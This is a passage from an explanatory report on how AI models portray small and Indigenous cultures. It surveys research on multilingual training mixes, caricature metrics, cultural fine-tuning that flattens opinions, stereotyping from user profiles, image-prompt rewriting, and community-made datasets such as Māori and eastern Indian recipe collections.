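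The Gamayun team also found that bad text in one language makes good text in another less useful. When they added Russian to an English model, its Russian kept improving. When they added Chinese from the same web collection, its Chinese soon stopped improving and its English suffered more than it had with Russian. They avoided part of the trade-off by raising the share of English midway through training from 37 percent to about 70 percent. The model caught up in English with a model trained mostly on English from the start, and kept its lead in the other languages. A developer could try the same with much smaller languages, though a model can lose its ability in a language once training no longer includes it.

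### Why speech came out differently

The most even sampling worked best for small languages in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), in which Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. They adjusted the weight of each language and, separately, of each source of recordings. The table gives the percentage of characters that a trial model got wrong, with languages grouped by how much transcribed speech they had:

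| Sampling | Much speech | Some speech | Little speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 6.75 | 8.09 | 26.40 |
| Partly evened out (used in the final models) | 6.54 | 7.86 | 23.09 |
| Fully even | 6.28 | 6.12 | 21.14 |

Even the languages with the most speech did better with equal shares. For a group of North American languages, the error rate fell from 13.4 to 8.2 percent, although the margins of error overlap.

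Keren and colleagues still chose the milder setting. Equal shares gave heavy weight to one collection that covers more than 1,000 languages but consists mostly of religious recordings. The resulting model got very good at those recordings but did worse than the milder version on noisier, more varied speech. In a related test, a model trained only on that collection got 36 percent of characters wrong on unfamiliar recordings, compared with 21 percent for one trained on a wider mix.

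The benefit extended beyond religious readings, as equal shares also gave the lowest error rate on spontaneous speech that Meta had commissioned for the project. The company aimed to record ten hours from ten paid native speakers in each of several hundred languages, prompting them with questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances.

The speech and text results conflict less than they seem to because the teams measured different things. The main figures from Foroutan and colleagues show how much performance in English drops, while Keren and colleagues tested the small languages themselves. A single model could get better at Northern Sámi and slightly worse at English.

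The training material differed too. Each recording came with a transcript, and Meta had people check samples of the commissioned speech for faults. They found wrong language labels in 20 of the 206 languages they covered. Text from the web is seldom checked this way. Speech recognition is also a narrower task, because a recogniser has to connect sounds with letters, and many languages share sounds. Meta's models had already been trained on more than four million hours of speech before training on these transcripts. A text model has to learn words and facts as well, and repeating a text in training can't add facts that the text doesn't contain. These explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them.

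### From prediction to portrayal

These experiments measure how well a model predicts, recognises, translates or classifies language, not how it portrays a people, and a better score needn't mean a better portrayal. A model's loss falls as its predictions get closer to real text, including the stereotypes in that text. If most of the test pages about the Sámi are travel pages, a model that predicts "reindeer" soon after "Sámi" will have a lower loss than one that predicts "engineer".

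Temperature sampling also sets weights by language, and much of the text that shapes how a model portrays a small culture is in English. If a developer multiplied the weight of Northern Sámi by ten, the model would still learn from the same English travel pages about the Sámi. The change would also give no added weight to what people from small cultures write about themselves in English, as most Cherokee do. Some of what a model learns from Sámi text might carry over into its English answers, but these studies don't show how much.

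A developer could instead give more weight to English text by Sámi writers. Sedova and colleagues found that mathematics pages and scientific papers, when scarce, followed much the same pattern as languages, so this would probably work in the narrow sense that the model would predict such writing better. Someone would have to choose the writers, and a collection of festival speeches would teach the model something different from a collection of office emails. The Indian story study also found that models often leave facts they have learned out of their stories, and training on the same facts more times may not change that.

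To test whether weight affects portrayal, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in how often they train on one people's text. Both would then write stories like the one about Elle, the Sámi engineer, and Sámi readers would judge them without knowing which model wrote which. None of the studies described here did this. It wouldn't be prohibitively expensive with small models, since each run of 100 billion tokens took Foroutan and colleagues about 18 hours on 256 processors. But such models may write too poorly for the result to apply to ChatGPT or Claude, and pretraining a large model twice would cost far more than fine-tuning an existing one on a culture's values and norms.

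## Whether training on a culture's values and norms produces caricature

Fine-tuning a finished model on a culture's values can be very cheap. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) did it for six dollars a model in *CultureLLM*. Developers do this so that the model answers as people from a given country would. They usually judge the result by cultural alignment, meaning how closely the model's answers match a survey of that country. Alignment usually rises, but several experiments have found that the model also loses many of the differences between people, and an alignment score can hide this loss.

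None of the studies described here trained a model on an Indigenous people's values. They used countries or broad demographic groups instead.

### Two scores for caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a method for measuring caricature in text that a model writes in somebody else's voice. A caricature sets its subject apart and exaggerates it, and the method scores each of these separately.

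To apply it to Elle, the Sámi engineer, a researcher would have a model write three sets of about a hundred comments each. In the first set, a Sámi person comments on dam inspection. In the second, "a person" comments on the same topic. In the third, a Sámi person comments without a set topic.

*Individuation* is how easily a program can tell the first set from the second. The program learns from 80 percent of the comments, then guesses which set each remaining comment came from. If it is right only half the time, the model is writing the same thing for Elle as for anyone else, and there is no caricature. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a Sámi engineer may well have different views on dams.

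*Exaggeration* is how far Elle's comments lean towards words about her people and away from words about the topic. The researcher first finds the words that best separate the third set from the second. These might be "reindeer" and "joik" on one side and "spillway" and "sensor" on the other. Software turns each word, as used in its sentences, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the average vector of the dam words from that of the Sámi words gives a direction, V. The score is then:

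(cos(E, V) − cos(D, V)) / (cos(S, V) − cos(D, V))

E is Elle's comments, D is the ordinary comments on dams and S is the Sámi comments without a topic. The cosine (cos) is higher when a text points more closely in the direction V. A score of 0 means that Elle's comments lean no further towards Sámi words than ordinary comments on dams do. A score of 1 means that they lean as far as the Sámi comments without a topic. If she designed tracking collars for reindeer, ordinary comments on that topic would mention reindeer too, so the word would raise her score less.

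Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. When the topic was computers and electronics, the persona described only as "a person" stuck to the topic, while the nonbinary persona wrote about identity. Broad topics produced more exaggeration than narrow ones, and scores fell as the researchers made a health topic more specific. Asking for a story about a Sámi engineer who finds a crack in a spillway might therefore produce less exaggeration than asking for "a story about a Sámi engineer". But none of the personas the paper discusses is Indigenous.

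A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The simulated women had low scores even though their posts contained several, and when GPT-4 had no topic to write about, it wrote a post in which a woman praised her new vacuum cleaner.

### Why accuracy favours the majority answer

Most experiments on cultural training use a simpler test, which is whether the model picks the same survey answers as real people. A model can score better on that test by flattening the differences among people within a culture.

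Suppose 60 percent of a group would answer yes to a question and 40 percent no, and a model has to answer for each member with no information that distinguishes them. If it always answers yes, it matches 60 percent of them. If it answers yes at random 60 percent of the time, it matches 52 percent on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second method reproduces the group's disagreement but scores lower. The same happens with any uneven split. With 90 to 10, the scores are 90 and 82 percent.

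*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of more than 600 groups of survey respondents, sorted by country, age, education and so on. A forecast that ignored these details and gave every group the same average spread of answers was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests. A model can therefore score well without learning how the groups differ.

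### Training on survey answers

Training data on a culture's values usually comes from the World Values Survey, in which researchers ask people in many countries about religion, politics, trust and family. To train CultureLLM, Li and colleagues chose 50 of the survey's questions, used GPT-4 to reword each one in several ways, and paired every version with a culture's average answer. They made models for nine cultures, which they defined by language, using answers from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic culture and from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. The Arabic model was trained to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women, and the English model was trained to disagree.

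The tuned models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent on average and did about as well as GPT-4. But nearly all of the tests involved judging whether a text was offensive, hateful, spam or something similar. Better answers would help someone who moderates an Arabic forum, but they don't show that the model portrays Iraqis any better. The method also flattens a culture by design, because it rewords each question without varying the answer. The Arabic model learned the same opinion from every version of the question about political leaders.

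Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured the downsides of such training. They trained models on individual people's answers instead of averages, which should have preserved more disagreement. The answers came from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Bolivia, Nigeria and New Zealand. The tuned models then answered 31 questions in the role of 80 other people from each country. The prompt gave each person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

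Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. The table shows what happened to variety. "Diversity" is how much the answers differed between people from different countries, and "options used" is how many different answers a model gave to a question on average:

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Options used, before → after | Most common human answer chosen (%), before → after |
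|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.5 → 1.1 | 41 → 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.1 → 1.5 | 41 → 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 1.7 | 42 → 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.7 → 1.1 | 41 → 56 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.4 → 1.4 | 39 → 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.6 → 1.2 | 40 → 55 |
| Real people | 37.9 | 3.6 | 50 |

After tuning, several models gave almost everyone the same answer to a question. Even when the training data excluded the United States and Australia, diversity stayed below 11 in every model and fell to 0.5 in Gemma.

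The shared answer wasn't always the most popular one. About 54 percent of people said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues think the models defaulted to a safe middle option. But even under their scoring, which gives partial credit for near misses, "somewhat" would have scored about 79 out of 100 and the models' answer about 74, so playing it safe can't be the whole explanation.

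Two features of the set-up make the gap between models and people look larger than it is. The researchers had each model always give its most likely answer, so a model that had correctly learned that 60% of people say yes and 40% say no would still have said yes every time. The human figure also includes disagreement between people with identical profiles, which no model could predict from a profile. Neither point explains the drop in variety after tuning, because the researchers tested the untuned models in the same way. But some of the lost variety may have been worthless, if the untuned models were assigning the differing answers to the wrong people.

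Zhang and colleagues also warn that tuning hurts the people whom models already represent worst, but their results for the group they give as an example, a group of Nigerians, are mixed. With the full training data, three of the six models got better at matching this group and three got worse, with the largest drop from 51.5 to 37.6. All six got worse only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

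### Is flattening built into the training?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from how neural networks learn. Networks tend to settle on simple solutions that use few independent directions among their internal numbers, which is known as low-rank bias. Pretraining has already fixed most of a model's structure, so on this account fine-tuning has little room to store what the model learns about cultures. The most common answers fill that room, and the model loses finer distinctions.

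As evidence, they recorded which of the models' internal units, or neurons, were most active during the survey questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons most active before tuning were still among the most active afterwards, and the newly active set was usually less than half the size of the old one. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model that has started to give everyone the same answer would probably use fewer neurons whatever the cause. The researchers say this analysis isn't a rigorous causal test. They also tried only one kind of fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and didn't test any method for preventing the loss.

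Their models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues used CultureLLM's method to tune newer open models, of up to 31 billion parameters, for Germany and Mexico. They then tested the models on topics absent from the training questions: happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. The Mexican training moved answers closer to the Mexican average, but the models got no better at reproducing the differences between groups of Mexicans. The German training moved full-text answers away from the German average. On a scale where 1 means the right amount of variation between groups, the typical score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico.

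Even the untuned models mostly failed to reproduce which groups resemble each other. Some varied their answers more than real people do, but in the wrong places. So making a tuned model's answers more varied would not be enough to solve the problem.

These results are closer to flattening than to caricature, because the models in the 14-country study gave Nigerians and New Zealanders more similar answers after training.

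### Training on what sets a culture apart

Richer training data may keep cultures more distinct. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on World Values Survey answers alone separated cultures poorly and made models worse at recalling facts. Adding accounts of how people are expected to behave in particular situations made the differences between cultures clearer, and adding descriptive material helped the models retain facts.

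Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, went further and chose their examples for being both representative and distinctive. A model writes several possible answers to a question about a culture, and 21 simulated judges score them. The judges are the same kind of model playing 15 ordinary people, three experts on the culture and three researchers who compare cultures. Each judge's score is:

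log p(culture | question, answer) − log p(culture | question)

The first score measures how much more confident the judge becomes about which culture is involved after reading the answer. A second rewards answers that differ from those of other cultures, and a third rewards examples that differ from the rest of the collection. The program then rewrites the question to get better answers and repeats the process.

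Across 15 cultures, training raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average score on tests of cultural knowledge, opinions and conversation from 53.2 to 62.5, and GPT-4.1's from 61.1 to 73.4. But role-play alone produced much of this gain. When told to play someone from the culture, the untrained Qwen scored 59.4 and the untrained GPT-4.1 scored 72.4. Qwen scored 58.3 when trained on CultureLLM's data, slightly below its score with role-play alone.

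The method also seems to preserve differences *between* cultures. Yao and colleagues trained models for China, Japan and Korea and checked each one against all three countries' survey answers. Training on their dataset rather than an older one made each model fit its own country better relative to the other two. Annotators from China, Japan, Poland and the United States also preferred the method's answers to those from other methods. However, they were rating how well an answer reflected the consensus in their culture, so a familiar cliché could score well.

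The main experiments don't test whether the training exaggerates a culture or hides disagreement within it, and there is reason to worry about both. The judges' formula gives an answer a higher score for making the culture easy to identify, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues call individuation. For the Sámi, an answer about reindeer would make a judge much more confident of the culture than one about a mortgage. The second score would also favour the reindeer answer, since few other peoples in Europe herd them. The third would add variety, but perhaps only in the form of other well-known markers, such as embroidered dress and joiks.

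The judges' knowledge also comes from the model. Yao and colleagues could use a model trained on a great deal of text by Chinese and American writers. For a small culture such as the Sámi, 21 simulated judges would mostly repeat the same few travel pages and ethnographies, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what Sámi people think.

### What a profile does to an individual

Developers can also skip the training and describe the user in the prompt. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, first with no information about the person and then with a short profile of age, education, occupation, continent, class and immigration status. In a third version, a conversation about careers or investments replaced the profile.

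For each person, the researchers found the typical answers of their demographic group and asked whether the model's predictions were closer to these than the person's real answers were. If one takes another member of the group at random instead of a model, this happens about 50 percent of the time. The table gives the rate for each model, along with accuracy, measured as the average correlation between predicted and real answers:

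| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Pulled towards the group: profile (%) | Pulled towards the group: conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
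| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0 | 19.5 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. To check that the demographic details caused the pull towards people's groups, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the pull. In the same five models, the pull was stronger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for all six details. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model pulled people further towards their group.

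Some pull towards the group average is unavoidable. If a model knows only that someone is a 45-year-old teacher in Africa, its best guess is the typical answer of such teachers, which will usually be closer to the average than the teacher's own answer. An assistant does harm when it treats that guess as knowledge of the person. Qwen 2.5 7B did worse than make a best guess, because the profile made its predictions less accurate while still pulling them towards the person's group for 69 percent of people.

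The profiles also produced results closer to caricature than the survey training did. Five of the seven models exaggerated differences between groups, and six understated differences within them. A user who mentions being Sámi in passing gives the assistant the same kind of label, although Zhong and colleagues didn't test ethnic group.

Conversation reduced the pull toward the group in every model, most of all in GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a conversation preserves more of the individual than a compact label does. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which showed the largest drops, were also less accurate after a conversation than with no information, so they moved away from the group without moving closer to the person. This is to be expected because GPT-5 wrote the users' side from the same profiles, so the conversations contained little evidence of what the real respondents believed.

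The researchers also tested four models with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the models moved further from the group's typical answers than they had with a profile, but this test measured only distance from the group. Real conversations may well help an assistant respond to the person rather than the group, since they contain evidence that a profile lacks, but these experiments don't yet establish that.

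### Telling a model which culture to speak for

The simplest correction is cultural prompting, in which a developer instructs the model to answer as someone from a particular country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested this on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Each model took a 24-question survey about work and life 50 times for each country. The study compared the averages with published national scores on six scales, such as individualism and respect for hierarchy.

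Seven of the eight models' answers moved closer overall to those of people in the six countries, by 4 to 31 percent where the paper gives a percentage. Llama 3.1's answers moved 27 percent further away. The results were worst for France, where every model told to be French gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. Since this happened despite all the French text in the models' training data, a one-line instruction is unlikely to work well for a people with very little text. The study compared averages, so it can't show whether the models gave every Japanese person the same opinions.

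Small changes in these surveys can alter the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that reversing the order of the answer options, or having models reply with a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, they prompted five models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers differed from real people's answers about six times as much as answers from different countries differed from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as much.

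The answer options also affect the results. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. A rise of two or three points in cultural alignment should therefore be treated as weak evidence unless it persists when the question format changes.

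### Corrections the user never sees

Image generators have had the most conspicuous failures. Google wanted its Gemini assistant to show a range of people, the same aim OpenAI had when it altered DALL-E 2 prompts. In February 2024, Gemini responded to requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what looked like Black and Native American women. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that its tuning had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

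The pictures of senators included Native people but still misrepresented their history. No Native American woman sat in the Senate in that century, so a picture that shows one there hides that exclusion. It arguably meets Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure, even though it adds Native people.

Image generators still rewrite prompts, and the rewriting now adds clichés about places. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, which all use a language model to expand the user's request before it reaches the image model. Developers can retrieve the expanded prompt, but people using the ordinary websites can't see it and usually can't turn the expansion off. The researchers submitted 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", first without a place and then for 31 combinations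 of language and country or region.

Requests set in the United States differed least from the version that named no place. For other places, the rewriting often added the same few words whatever the subject. It added snow, pines and birches to requests set in Finland, even those about advertising, politics and family life. It added chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico. In the Swiss and Nordic cases, 77 to 96 percent of the rewritten requests contained at least one of the ten most typical words.

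Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused the clichés in the pictures by giving the original and rewritten requests to two open image models that don't rewrite requests. The rewritten requests produced more stereotyped pictures, with kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones and pubs for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and dhotis even when given the original requests. The test covered four English-speaking settings, with a smaller check on Switzerland, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting and the image model each contributed to the pyramids in pictures of Egypt. None of the settings represented an Indigenous people as such.

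Here the correction itself produces caricature, but this problem is easier to fix than a flaw introduced in training, because a developer can read the rewritten requests, count how often "snow" appears and change the instructions without retraining the image model.

### A small people inside a national average

A model tuned to match a country may get worse at representing an Indigenous people within it. Māori make up about 17 percent of New Zealanders. Suppose 70 percent of Māori would answer yes to a question, compared with 30 percent of other New Zealanders. About 37 percent of the country would then answer yes, so a model that always answers no would match about 63 percent of New Zealanders but only 30 percent of Māori. A developer who checked only the national score would see a respectable result and miss the problem.

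The experiments couldn't have detected caricature of Indigenous groups within a country. Zhang and colleagues included New Zealand and Bolivia among their 14 countries, but their descriptions of respondents left out ethnic group. Da Silva and colleagues divided Mexicans by age, sex, education, employment and marital status, so a Nahua farmer and a farmer with no Indigenous background could fall into the same group.

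A model's survey answers are also a poor guide to how it portrays people, as the gap between stories and quiz answers in the Indian story study suggests. A model could get the survey wrong and still write a good story. A more direct experiment would have a model write about ordinary subjects, such as a broken lift or a job interview, before and after training it on an Indigenous people's survey answers. Researchers could use Cheng and colleagues' two scores to check whether the writing had drifted from the subject towards the people, and readers from that people could judge whether the characters still differed from one another. National surveys probably include too few members of most Indigenous peoples to supply the training data, so researchers would have to ask the people themselves, who might also want to choose the questions.

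## Whether data made by communities gives better results

Machine-translating English text is faster than asking a people to write or record its own material. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chip maker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes a collection of about 2.83 trillion tokens made this way. The team translated English web pages, mathematics, computer code and question-and-answer text into India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages, including Santali, a tribal language. In tests across twelve languages, models that continued training on this text, mixed with text first written in Indian languages, improved more in knowledge and reasoning than models that used existing public collections. But because every translated document began in English, the collection can teach a model to discuss subjects like algebra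 in Santali but can teach it very little about Santal culture, such as what Santals eat.

Supporters of community control say that who makes the data matters as much as how much there is. The argument from rights needs no experiment, but whether community control improves output can be tested. Testing is harder because researchers often call a dataset community-made even when speakers supplied material for a project that somebody else designed. In a community-led dataset, the people it concerns decide its purpose, content and terms of use.

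### A thousand recipes from eastern India

For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages: Assamese, Bodo, Ho, Kaman Mishmi, Khasi, Khortha, Meitei, Mundari, Sadri and Santali. They call all ten endangered, which fits Kaman Mishmi well but seems odd for Assamese, a state's official language with millions of speakers. The 394 contributors, all but 26 of them women, used an app from Karya, an Indian organisation that pays rural people for digital work.

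Karya began with a trial in which about 30 Sadri-speaking women from three villages each recorded one recipe. For each language, it then hired a local native speaker as coordinator, who recruited 30 to 50 women. The women photographed each step while cooking and later added written or spoken captions. Nearly two-thirds of the steps have spoken narration, and the whole collection contains about 214,000 words and 46 hours of audio. The coordinator checked each recipe before Karya paid $8.68 for it, and project managers made spot checks across the languages. Most participants submitted two to five recipes, earning roughly $17.50 to $43.50.

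Native speakers translated three recipes from each language into English for a test of six models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.1 and Aya Expanse 8B. Each model translated the recipes twice, first with only the recipe and then with a prompt that also described the language and its speakers, gave sample translations, and included instructions to keep local terms and the recipe's structure. The scores ran from 1 to 5 for meaning, fluency, ease of understanding and cultural fit.

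With the recipe alone, most of the translations were unusable. All six models improved with the added context. Mistral went from nonsense, at 1.0, to usable translations at 4.0 or higher. Gemini had the best average both times, and with context it often got perfect or nearly perfect ratings. Its versions of two sentences show what the context did and didn't repair:

| Translator | The dish | The tools |
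|---|---|---|
| Human | Star fruit and fish curry | Wok, lid, ladle, mortar and pestle, bowl, knife, vegetable basket |
| Gemini, recipe only | Bamboo shoot and fish | Pan, knife, cutting board, spatula, bowl, ladle, gas stove |
| Gemini, with context | Star fruit with fish | Mortar and pestle, chopping board, knife, stirring spoon, large cooking pot, cleaver, bowl |

The context restored the star fruit and the mortar and pestle, but the chopping board, which people hardly ever use in these kitchens, appeared in both versions. Elsewhere, models turned silkworms into mushrooms and *jhingi*, a gourd, into prawns. In a Ho recipe for drumstick, a long green pod, the cook mentions having learned the dish from a grandfather. One machine version called the dish a vegetable curry and listed "Wait for the elderly to wake up" among the ingredients. Most of the errors were harder to spot because the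 English was good. Nearly every model scored higher for fluency than for meaning, which Joshi and colleagues call "fluent falsehood".

AI models assigned the scores, and people checked a sample of them. Joshi and colleagues name the judge as Gemini 2.5 Flash in one place, which would mean it scored its own work, and as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in another. The Igbo study found that Gemini scored cultural accuracy far too high, although the judges in Joshi and colleagues' study had a human translation for comparison. With only 30 recipes, small differences between models mean little, but a jump from 1 to 4 is probably real.

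This experiment doesn't show that it matters who writes the data. No model was given context written by an outsider, for example from a guidebook and a dictionary, so the gain could have come from the sample sentences, the notes on the language or the instruction not to impose Western ideas. The recipes are stronger evidence for the value of community-made data, as test material. Translating an English cookery site into Bodo would not have produced a question about silkworms, and the models' worst mistakes would have stayed hidden. The contributors also spelled as they liked, and some used Latin letters where translation programs expect the Devanagari script. A tidier dataset would have left out these normal variations in how people write.

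### Māori models on a university's own computers

Researchers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand tried to build assistants that would work in Māori without sending any data overseas. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes their tests of about a dozen open models, the latest from 2024, mostly on graphics cards that a hobbyist could buy. The team gathered Māori theses, government documents, parliamentary debates, old newspapers, Wikipedia articles and a Bible. Fine-tuning also needed examples of questions and answers, and there were very few good ones in Māori, so the team put part of an English set through Google Translate. A native speaker judged the translations poor. The team also made artificial pairs from the theses, treating one sentence as a question and the next as its answer.

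The results were bad. One model wrote that the governments of India and Asia had made the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Another, asked in Māori about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement, mistranslated the question instead of answering it, producing "Give me a handful of kumara from the King's storehouse". The researchers blame poor or scarce data. That seems likely, but they trained on authentic and machine-translated text together, so their results can't show which caused the errors.

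They then left the models unchanged and used software to find relevant passages in a Māori document for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Most models still repeated the question, gave some form of "I don't know" or produced nonsense. Llama 3.1, asked what a *korowai* (a cloak) is for, answered "chocolate". NeMo, a model from Mistral and NVIDIA, did best. The researchers call its answers reasonable, but only one of the three samples they give comes close to the answer they expected. A closing summary puts NeMo's accuracy at 82 percent, but the tests described don't support that figure. The search software may have been part of the problem, because its vocabulary didn't seem to include Māori. So a community can have excellent documents and still get poor answers if the model can barely handle the language.

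One team trained a program to tell machine-translated Māori from authentic Māori. It was right about 98 percent of the time, although it tended to label short sentences as translated. This suggests that the two kinds of text differ a great deal, but the program may partly have learned to recognise their subjects. The translated text came from general English instructions, and one sample is about an algorithm, while a sample of the authentic text is a formal greeting.

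The result for speech transcription was the opposite. OpenAI's Whisper, trained on Māori audio from the web, transcribed the language so well that the researchers didn't try to improve it. For this task, a large amount of data that Māori had no say over was enough to produce a good tool, whatever one thinks of how the company got the data.

### One woman's voice

The University of Waikato's synthetic Māori voice was built from one speaker's recordings. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at the university, wanted young people to hear computers speak the dialect of Waikato-Maniapoto, Keegan's own region. According to University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), a well-known local authority on the language recorded thousands of sentences, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built the voice from them. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori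 led sovereign AI* (2026) adds that Māori language experts worked on it. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives another motive, the need for what Keegan calls "sovereign digital systems".

The university says the resulting voice is hard to tell from the speaker's own, but gives no ratings from listeners. A large collection of mixed Māori speech would have been a poor substitute for her recordings because it would have lacked the accent Keegan wanted. Dialects also differ in their words, so an ancestor is *tupuna* in some places and *tipuna* in others. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) contrasts the project with the "pan-Māori" voices of other tools, and Keegan hopes other tribes will use the same process to make their own voices. The project is the clearest case where the choice of speaker mattered more than the amount of speech, though the same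 would be true of a voice for Yorkshire English.

Ownership is less clear. Keegan objects to foreign companies' Māori models because "we don't own the output", and PulseAugur's *NZ academics build sovereign Māori text-to-speech AI* calls community ownership of the data and the output a priority. The university's announcement doesn't name an owner for either. Google funded the project with an unrestricted gift of an undisclosed sum. The project plan, University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice*, lists Te Hiku Media as a partner and credits it with already solving the pronunciation problem for Māori.

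### What teachers in Hawaiʻi caught

People who know a culture can also contribute by judging what a model writes. The workshops on Oʻahu, where teachers objected to the pineapple puzzle, were also meant to help Zhao and colleagues design tools that teachers could use to check AI output themselves.

The teachers noticed problems that most outsiders would miss. Every child in an AI-generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom looked Polynesian, but one teacher guessed that about 30 percent of the pupils at their own school were white. Another said that somebody in Kansas might take the picture for a real classroom. AI-generated texts in Hawaiian lacked the *ʻokina*, the mark for a catch in the throat, and one letter used phrases that nobody would put in a letter.

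But living in Hawaiʻi didn't guarantee that participants would notice the problems. Some saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle. When one group looked at a faulty picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, they said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another group rejected the pictures at once, and said that many teachers newly arrived from the mainland would use such output "without thinking twice". A company that had 22 local teachers vote on its pictures could therefore have approved a bad one.

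The most distinctive tool the teachers designed would trace where an answer's source got its knowledge. Besides the author's name, which an ordinary citation gives, they wanted to know who the author's *kumu*, or teacher, had been, because a Hawaiian proverb can have several readings and there is no answer key to settle which is right. Nor was it enough for them that a source was in Hawaiian. One teacher recalled an old newspaper, written entirely in Hawaiian, that told its readers surfing was bad. Two other designs would show whose perspectives an answer includes or omits, and let teachers and pupils flag suspicious passages.

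Zhao and colleagues didn't build any of these, so nobody knows whether they would work. Each teacher spent an hour after school in a workshop and received a $40 gift card. A working tool would require much more, because somebody would have to collect trusted sources, record who taught whom and settle disagreements, year after year. Teachers already felt they had to "double-check" every answer from a program meant to save them time. Some in the Hawaiian-language programme were also afraid to put their own materials online, where hostile people might twist them. The groups disagreed about who should run the tool. One preferred state education officials, one wanted no government involvement, and one would leave it to each school.

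### Inuit categories for outsiders' writing

A project in Arctic Canada deals with accounts that outsiders have already published. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society and the community of Cambridge Bay, where a shared list of terms began at a workshop on muskoxen in January 2024. Inuit participants defined the terms in their own way instead of choosing from a scientific vocabulary. The list grew through calls over nearly two years and now has nine groups, including food, governance and knowledge holders. The Inuit partners also wanted people to be properly credited, such as an elder who coins a new word in Inuinnaqtun, their endangered dialect.

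The researchers used the list to search 417 reports and articles, about 31,000 pages, for references to Inuit and their knowledge. They also used it to check whether the text presented people as contributors or only as subjects. One part of the software found more than 100,000 names of people, places, organisations and topics. An expert reviewed a fifth of these names and accepted 95 percent of those reviewed. Three academics who work with Indigenous communities checked 105 longer passages.

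That is good accuracy for a sorting program, but the Inuit partners still have to check the results. Azin and colleagues also didn't compare their categories with a list drawn up by scientists alone. They hope eventually to build a chatbot on the approved material. If that works, the community could at least mark which of the outsiders' accounts it accepts.

### Native speakers against machine translation

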